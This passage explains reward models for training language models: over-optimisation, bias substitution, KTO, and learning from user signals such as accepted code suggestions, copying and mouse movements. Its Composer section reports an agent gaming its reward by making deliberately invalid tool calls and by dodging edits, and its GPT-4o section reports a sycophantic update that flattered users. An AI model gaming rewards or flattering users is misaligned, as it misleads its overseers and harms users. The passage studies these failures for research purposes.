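Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared this implied score with explicit reward models. They trained three language models, with 2 or 7 billion parameters, on one collection of comparisons at a time and tested them on new pairs from that collection and from others. On pairs from the same collection, the two methods were about equally accurate, with the explicit reward model ahead in 52% of runs. On pairs from other collections, the explicit reward model was more accurate in over 90% of runs, and the implied score was less accurate by 3 percentage points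 on average and by up to 7.

The difference also affected later training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of score to label new answers for two more rounds of direct preference optimisation. The model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implied score.

Explicit and implicit reward models can use the same data, loss and language model, so the difference in how well they generalize must come from how they calculate the score. According to *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), the implicit score depends more on superficial cues in individual tokens. An explicit reward model calculates its score from the network's internal representation of the answer, in which "certainly" and "of course" may look similar. An implicit reward model adds up changes in the probabilities of particular words, and making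 "certainly" more probable doesn't necessarily make "of course" more probable.

### Picking the best of 1,000

A score that predicts new pairs well can still be unreliable when a program searches for high-scoring answers. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance.

This score orders 75% of random pairs correctly. In half of all pairs, the difference in error favours the better answer, so the score is right. In the other half, it favours the worse answer, but the score is still right in half of those cases because the difference in quality is larger than the difference in error.

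When a program picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers, the winner's score is on average 4.58 standard deviations of quality above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so each accounts for half of that lead. The winner's quality is therefore on average only 2.29 standard deviations above the mean, while the quality of the best answer would be 3.24 above it.

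This error reduces the benefit of searching but never makes a longer search harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. For independent, normally distributed quality and error, the real share of the winner's lead is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

This share is always positive, so a higher score still means higher expected quality. Expected quality can fall as the score rises only if the score has another kind of error.

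Suppose one answer in 1,000 also contains a phrase that adds 10 to its score but doesn't affect its quality. The last column of the table shows the winner's true quality in this case.

| Answers to choose from | Apparent lead of the winner, without the phrase | Real lead, without the phrase | Real lead, with the phrase in 1 of 1,000 answers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
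| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.97 |

Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives very high scores to answers containing a certain phrase, which appears in about one answer in 1,000. If the model chooses among four answers, the phrase will rarely appear in any of them. Among 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains it, and the model will then almost certainly choose such an answer. A test on random pairs would not reveal the problem, because accuracy falls only from 75% to 74.95%.

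Sorting four sensible routes is like the first row. The route adviser may badly misjudge a strange detour, but it can't recommend one that isn't on the list. Training a language model against a score is more like the last row, except that the search doesn't stop at 1,000 answers. Each update makes high-scoring answers more common, and the next search starts from the updated model.

### Over-optimisation

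Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated its scores as true quality and used its choices between answers to train smaller reward models. They then optimised against these smaller models, either by picking the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning.

As the learned score rose, true quality first rose too and then fell. To describe the curves, the researchers used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. For the best of n answers it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.6 for four answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in true quality was about

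- d(α − βd) for picking the best of n answers
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and on the method. In the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to selections from at most 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

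"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the decline in answer quality under heavy optimization mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better during training, a reward model may keep giving higher scores as answers get longer, without limit. Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Under simplifying assumptions, collecting fresh comparisons in k rounds adds βd log k to the final quality in reinforcement learning, where d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point and β is a fitted coefficient. This agrees with what Christiano and colleagues found when they collected comparisons throughout training. The comparisons in the scaling study came from simulated humans who never made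 mistakes, so its results don't include any damage from people misjudging the answers.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods. Correcting for response length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

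Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for true qualities that follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. For the best of 1,000 answers, K is 5.9 and the limit is 3.4σ, just above the 3.24 that perfect selection achieves in the worked example. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further optimisation adds risk without raising the limit.

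Because of the logarithm, each extra comparison adds less to the gain. If the gain grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, doubling the gain achieved with 100 comparisons takes about 100 million comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people, and picked from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, and log M alone explained 99.0%. The test clearly rules out gains proportional to M or √M, but it barely distinguishes between the two logarithmic rules.

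Over-optimisation gets worse when the prompts are unfamiliar as well. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) optimised against several reward models on prompts from a different source than the training data. One method learned separate scores for quality and length, to stop length from inflating the quality score, but true quality still fell during reinforcement learning. Quality held up better when the reward model also learned to predict ratings for several attributes, such as correctness and verbosity, from the same internal features. The study measured true quality with a reward model, the one built on Mistral 7B that later had trouble with research reports, so this result is only as reliable as that model's scores for ordinary answers.

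### Shifting the pressure to another bias

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show how correcting one bias can make another worse. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against the top-ranked reward model on RewardBench 2 and subtracted a penalty for every 100 tokens to discourage long answers.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
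| Average confidence stated in answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. But the language model became more confident and got more open-ended questions wrong. Training against the same reward model without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. A likely reason is that shorter answers leave out words of caution, and reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound confident.

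A correction can also seem to work because of how researchers measure it. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method for removing the effect of length after training. Across all answers in one test, it reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a program that picks the best answer compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, and for three of them the link with length was stronger than before the correction.

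Lamparth and colleagues prove that no benchmark with a fixed set of answers can reliably detect when a correction for bias in a reward model fails or does harm, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the benchmark the same and changes only the language model at the start of training. The benchmark score is identical in all four cases they consider, but the effect of the correction differs. With one starting model, the correction works. With the others, it works but strengthens another bias, replaces one bias with another and lowers quality, or removes something useful.

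Developers can tell these cases apart by measuring the true quality of the answers after optimisation, along with several traits such as length, confidence and flattery. A review of 30 published works on correcting biases found none that reported all of these measurements. Even a full report would cover only the traits that someone thought to measure.

### Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

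When a reward model is used just to choose among answers, only the order of its scores matters, as Sun and colleagues argued. In reinforcement learning, the sizes of the gaps between scores also determine how fast the language model learns.

Suppose a language model is equally likely to write answers A, B and C, where A is the best and C the worst. One reward model scores them 0.01, 0 and −0.01, which is the right order. Another scores them 1, −1 and 0, which wrongly ranks C above B. In a simple version of reinforcement learning, the push towards an answer is its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. For A, this is 0.0033 with the first reward model and 0.33 with the second, so training with the less accurate one starts 100 times faster.

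Multiplying the first model's scores by 100 would remove this difference, and developers often put scores on a common scale. But rescaling doesn't help if the accurate reward model has large score gaps only for answers that the language model almost never writes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that learning is slow whenever the scores of likely answers have a low variance. The time needed to reach a given improvement has a lower limit proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so if the variance falls to a thousandth, this limit becomes ten times as long.

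In their main experiment, the researchers again used a large reward model to define true quality. They trained five reward models on its choices and made a sixth by compressing the large model's scores into a narrower range while keeping their order. The sixth was therefore perfectly accurate, but training on it raised true quality much more slowly than training on the less accurate models. For the first few passes through the data, training on one of the learned reward models even improved true quality more than training on true quality directly.

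After one pass of training, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the reward model's scores and −0.40 with its accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of them built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about typical reward models. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because with an inaccurate reward model, true quality levels off sooner and may then fall.

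A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark can also differ from its accuracy on the answers a language model writes during training. One reward model ordered 76% of benchmark pairs correctly but only 59% of pairs written by the language model. Another, trained entirely on that language model's answers, ordered 63% of benchmark pairs and 66% of the language model's pairs correctly. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with the first pattern worked poorly for training language models.

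Malik and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with success at picking the best of 16 answers. In reinforcement learning, however, reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results, and some of the highest-scoring ones brought little improvement. Those models were built from a different line of language models than the one being trained, or had learned from different prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own language model, rather than use the finished reward model.

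### What constraints and readable weights can prevent

Fiechter and Rogers banned negative weights in their route adviser, so a planner can never improve a route's score just by making the route longer. This holds for every possible route, including those that no driver has compared, which no benchmark score can guarantee.

The constraint doesn't ensure that the remaining weights are right, though. In the earlier example with a single comparison, it led to a weight of 0.1 per minute and zero per kilometre. A planner with these weights would take a 100-kilometre detour to save one minute. To prevent that, the adviser needs comparisons between fast, long routes and slow, short ones, such as Ge and colleagues' method would select.

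Readable weights make such mistakes easier to find before anyone uses the function. Joachims could see how much his search engine rewarded a page for matching the query in its title, and the same weight applied to every page. Lamparth and colleagues calculate similar weights for reward models by fitting a weighted sum of named features, such as length and confidence, to the models' scores. But these weights only summarise the scores of one set of answers, and they can change when training changes the answers.

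A fully readable function can assess only what its developers have named and measured. A weighted sum of length, headings and matching words, for example, can't reliably identify which of four solutions to a mathematics problem is correct. Adding one readable term to a reward model doesn't combine the advantages of the two approaches. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, the length penalty had a known sign and size, but the rest of the score could still reward unfounded confidence.

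## Accept and ignore signals in training language models, 2023 to 2026

Developers pay for most of the comparisons that train reward models, but chatbots and code editors can record free feedback when users copy an answer, accept a suggestion, press a thumbs-down button or type a complaint. Like the records of the calendar assistants, each of these records usually contains one answer and the user's reaction to it rather than a comparison of two answers. Most answers get no explicit reaction. Only 1 to 3% of users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, according to an estimate that Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) cite in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*.

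### KTO

Direct preference optimisation needs two answers to the same prompt. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only one answer and a label of "good" or "bad". The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point.

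KTO uses the same score as direct preference optimisation, here called r, which measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began. With equal weights for both labels, the loss is

- 1 − σ(β(r − z)) for a good answer
- 1 − σ(β(z − r)) for a bad answer.

Here σ is the logistic function, β is a constant and z is the reference point, which is the average of r over the model's own answers. Sampling those answers would be slow, so the program estimates z by pairing each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, averaging r over these pairs and replacing a negative average with zero.

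Suppose β is 0.1 and a good answer has r = 10. If z is 0, the loss is 0.27. If training has also made other answers more probable, raising z to 10, the loss is 0.5, the same as before training. The model lowers this loss only by raising the probability of good answers more than that of answers in general.

KTO's reference point, z, works like the threshold θ in the classifier for accepted and declined meetings, since good answers should score above it and bad ones below it. The classifier learns θ from the labels, while KTO calculates z from how far training has moved the model. All the examples in a batch share one z, so KTO also puts responses to different requests on a single scale.

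The loss can't exceed 1, which limits the damage from wrong labels. If someone presses thumbs-up by mistake on an answer for which β(r − z) is −9, the loss is so flat that its gradient is about 1/2,000 of its size at the reference point. But a correct label that is hard to fit has just as little effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect direct preference optimisation to work better when the comparisons contain few errors and contradictions.

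Usage records often contain far more acceptances than rejections, or the reverse. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting the examples so that the good ones count for 1 to 1.5 times as much in total as the bad ones. This reverses the human tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains, although they suggest giving bad examples more weight when the aim is to prevent harm. If a user accepts 10 suggestions, declines 10 and ignores 80, and the developer labels the ignored ones "bad", each accepted suggestion should get 9 to 13.5 times the weight of each bad one. This corrects the imbalance, but the developer still doesn't know whether the 80 ignored suggestions were bad.

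KTO did about as well as or better than direct preference optimisation in experiments on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Trained on the same comparisons, one 7-billion-parameter model solved 53.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with KTO and 40.0% with direct preference optimisation. With another model, the researchers kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. KTO still won 63% of contests against reference answers, compared with 60% for direct preference optimisation on the full data, though that difference is within the margin of error. KTO also kept its advantage in a test where the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers.

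The researchers took all of these labels from existing preference data by calling each preferred answer good and each rejected one bad, which they describe as a naive assumption. The experiments show that training can work without pairs, but they don't test labels that users give, or fail to give, while using a product.

### A reward for accepted code

A code completion program must also decide when to suggest nothing. The Tab feature in the code editor Cursor predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor's developer began in 2025 to train this feature on users' responses.

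An older solution is to add a filter. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that the rival tool GitHub Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. It hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained the model itself to avoid unwanted suggestions. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns on average

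0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The average reward is positive only if p is above 25%. It is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance. For any other threshold t, the rewards would be 1 − t and −t. The real reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and the chance to continue elsewhere in the code.

Cursor's reward assigns a fixed value to showing nothing, so it can be used to decide whether a suggestion is worth showing, which a ranking support vector machine can't do. It also counts every suggestion the user doesn't accept as a failure, even one the user merely ignored. This assumption is safer for code suggestions than for meeting requests, because an unwanted code suggestion distracts the user whether or not they dismiss it.

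The training algorithm makes actions with high rewards more likely, but it needs users' responses to suggestions from the current version of the model. Cursor therefore releases new versions throughout the day. It handles more than 400 million requests a day and takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect enough data for the next step.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of the new model's 79, and the number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. Hiding 21 unwanted suggestions from the old model would have been enough to raise its acceptance rate by 27%. The figures are good evidence that the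 new model interrupts people less, but not that it writes better code.

### How an agent avoided its penalties

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report two ways the agent learned to avoid penalties without doing better work.

At first, the developers discarded every example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting invalid tool calls as failures. Christiano and colleagues had guarded against a similar problem with the pendulum that moved off the screen.

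The other problem came from a part of the reward that depended on the agent's edits. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. A reward of zero for doing nothing had been useful for code suggestions, because the developers wanted fewer of them, but the same incentive would lead an agent to do less and less of its job. The developers noticed the change while monitoring how often Composer edited code, and they adjusted the reward.

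In a test with users, the trained version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are small, but whether an edit stays in the code is better evidence of its quality than whether someone accepted it when it first appeared.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating by an agent is easier to catch with real users, because people who need working code will complain, whereas a simulation just gives the agent a higher score. Users' complaints reveal only the faults that they notice and dislike.

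### Thumbs-up and the ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic, a fault that many users seemed to like. The chatbot flattered users, but it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

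According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. The company considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

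This can happen even when the main signal scores the right answer higher. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal counts half as much as the main one, the honest answer scores higher, by 1.15 to 1.0. If both count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.4 to 1.3. Training against the combined score then pushes the model towards flattery, and over-optimisation can lead it to produce answers well outside the range that users rated.

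Testing on users didn't catch the sycophancy. The small group who tried the new model appeared to like it, and its results on OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

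OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced a plan to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. OpenAI didn't publish a version of the update without the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy that reward caused.

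### Estimating what silence means

Cursor could count an ignored suggestion as a failure because it wanted to predict whether users would accept suggestions. A chatbot's developer wants to know whether an answer was good, but a satisfied user often reads it and leaves without giving feedback. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) proposed a way to learn from records of user behavior without treating a lack of feedback as rejection.

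The main example is copying. In the model, a user copies an answer only if the user likes it and is also inclined to act. That inclination depends on the kind of answer. People often copy a useful fact into a document, but they rarely copy part of a casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it. This gives four groups, according to whether the user likes the answer and whether the user is inclined to act, and copying is observed only in the group where both are true.

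| Group | Likes the answer | Inclined to act | Record | Share of uncopied factual answers | Share of uncopied casual replies |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Copy | – | – |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Nothing | 78% | 4% |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Nothing | 13% | 57% |
| Negative and passive | No | No | Nothing | 9% | 38% |

The last two columns come from a worked example in which users like 60% of both kinds of answer. They are inclined to act on 90% of factual answers but only 10% of casual replies. If q is the chance that a user likes an answer and a is the chance that the user is inclined to act, then the chance that the user liked an uncopied answer is

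q(1 − a) / (1 − qa).

This chance falls from 60% to 13% when a factual answer is not copied, but only to 57% when a casual reply is not copied.

The method trains one network to estimate q and another to estimate a. It uses the current estimates to divide each uncopied answer among the three silent groups, then trains both networks on the divided answers. The casual reply would count 57% as a liked answer and 43% as a disliked one. The method recalculates these shares as the estimates change.

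Wang and colleagues tested this on three collections of answers that people or AI systems had already rated. They hid the ratings and simulated which of the good answers a user would copy. The table shows how much of the variation in the true ratings each method explained, where 1 is perfect.

| Collection | Silence counts as dislike | Best competing method | Four groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
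| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Existing methods already achieved most of the improvement over the simple reading, and the new method added 0.03 to 0.05. Both parts of the correction mattered. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the result fell to 0.68 without the group of satisfied but silent users, and to 0.65 when the network that estimates people's inclination to act stayed fixed. The researchers also used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. Its score on HarmBench, a safety test, was 0.93 with the new method, 0.91 with the best competitor and 0.84 when silence counted as dislike.

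The corrected loss provably equals, on average, the loss computed from the true preferences, but only if the estimated shares of the groups are right. The records alone can't guarantee that they are, because they show only the product of q and a. If users copy 6% of a certain kind of answer, they may like 60% of those answers and copy 10% of the ones they like, or like 10% and copy 60% of the ones they like. The formula also treats q and a alike, so something else has to separate them, such as the networks' features or starting weights.

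Real users would be harder to model than the simulated ones. The method assumes that everyone who copies an answer likes it, so it doesn't account for accidental clicks or people who copy an answer to show others how bad it is. Joachims made a weaker assumption about clicks, since he only compared a clicked page with those the user had passed over.

### Complaints and praise in chat logs

Chatbot users can also say what they think of an answer in their next message. Someone who asks "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" shows that the previous answer lacked that label. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such messages in LMSYS and WildChat, two large collections of real conversations. LMSYS users mostly wanted to test chatbots, while WildChat users got free access in exchange for sharing their conversations.

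The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Later in long conversations, more than half of the messages contained feedback, but praise was rare. Praise was also a poor guide to what developers should encourage. The prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised chatbots for complying with harmful requests.

To analyse more conversations, they used a language model to find the feedback. On the 109 conversations, the model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. Some of the noise in the training data therefore came from the model's errors rather than from the users.

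The researchers then compared several ways of training on WildChat. They used KTO to encourage answers that people had praised and discourage those they had complained about. They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers, either from the original prompt alone or from the prompt and the user's complaint. The table shows results for two language models with 7 billion parameters. MT-Bench consists of short questions written for the test, while WildBench has longer requests from real users.

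| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints, with KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, guided by the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

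KTO improved the results of Mistral, the weaker model, but barely changed Vicuna's on the short questions and lowered them on the long ones. Answers guided by complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench but did worse on WildBench than answers written without complaints. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, so a model trained to infer unstated preferences may follow those requests less closely.

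The largest gains came from the stronger model's answers, and random prompts worked better than complaints on WildBench. A plentiful signal therefore isn't necessarily more useful than a good answer from another model. Complaints may still be useful, because a product's developer could read them more accurately and train on complaints about its current model, whereas these conversations involved older ones.

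### Mouse and eye movements

Mouse and eye movements can be recorded even when a user writes nothing. In June 2026, Chang and colleagues published a study of 59 paid workers who asked chatbots about topics from Wikipedia. About ten times a second, the study's website recorded where the mouse pointed and, through a webcam, where the workers were looking. In 695 cases, a worker saw two answers side by side and chose the better one.

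The text of the answers was a poor predictor of which one the worker would choose. A reward model given only the text was right 55% of the time, and the general-purpose model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 53% of the time. With features from mouse and eye movements, accuracy rose to 64%. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers used all the data, including the test cases, to pick the 50 most useful features. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%.

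The signal is plausible because people tend to spend more time on an answer they like and read further into it, and they have to move the mouse to scroll through a long one. Eye movements helped more with short answers, which people can read without touching the mouse.

The researchers then used the predicted choices to train eight small language models. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 10 before and after this step, and the average improvement depended on the source of the choices:

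- 0.12 with predictions from the text alone
- 0.35 with mouse features
- 0.19 with both mouse and eye features
- 0.11 with the workers' own stated choices.

Each figure has a standard error of about 0.05. Mouse movements clearly helped, but the last result doesn't show that they reveal more than a stated choice, because the training differed. The predictions came with confidence levels, which the training method used to give clear cases more weight. The stated choices had none, so the researchers trained on them with a different version of the loss.

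Ordinary users may also behave differently from these workers, who had agreed to the recording, had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and knew they would have to judge every answer. The method's reward model needs a person's movements as input, so it can't score an answer that nobody has read, and each new round of training requires showing more answers to users. Chang and colleagues warn that the method's success could encourage companies to track people without their consent.

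### Waiting for a clear verdict

A developer can also discard every reaction that isn't clear. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp tested this in November 2026 with a small language model that shopped in a simulated online store. Each night, the model trained on the attempts accepted that day. When the true outcome determined which attempts were accepted, the model's score on new tasks rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, it improved at first and then declined.

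Another version used a separate model to classify the simulated user's reaction. Some simulated users were polite about failures, for example thanking the shopping model for trying before they left, and the classifier labeled some of these reactions as successes. Three of five runs collapsed to scores between 0 and 3 after the first night, each because of one to three such mistakes.

Kongsilp then had the reader decide, before rating a reaction, whether it was a clear verdict on the result. If it wasn't, the model learned nothing from the attempt. In recorded reactions, this reduced the share of polite failures that the reader mistook for success from 15.8% to 1.0%. However, it also reduced the share of plain acceptances that the reader recognised from 70% to 59%.

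Four of five runs then scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 scored by the model that learned from true outcomes. But by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22. Few of their lessons were wrong, but they had only about two a day, compared with about 20 for the model that learned from true outcomes. Kongsilp couldn't establish whether this shortage caused the decline.

Even a clear verdict can be wrong if the user can't check the result. In a second test, a model handled customer service requests that required changes to a database the simulated customers couldn't see. The reader understood their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. After training on the reader's verdicts, the larger of two models, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 4% of tasks, down from 23%. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, but with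 three runs of each kind, the difference between the two training methods isn't statistically significant.

Kongsilp wrote the simulated shoppers and improved the reader after seeing it fail on them, so the shopping results may overstate how well it works. The shopping model also learned something very simple, mainly to complete a purchase instead of browsing until its time ran out. The advice to abstain is therefore better supported for small models that learn from few examples than for a company with millions of users.

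Cursor's experience shows that abstaining also has a drawback: if unclear cases never count against a model, training may favour behaviour that produces them. Kongsilp suggests mixing in verifiable outcomes and learning from what people do later, such as cancelling a booking or returning a purchase, which people don't do out of politeness. Cursor's record of whether an edit stays in the code is evidence of this kind, but it takes longer to collect, and a bad edit can survive because nobody has noticed it.
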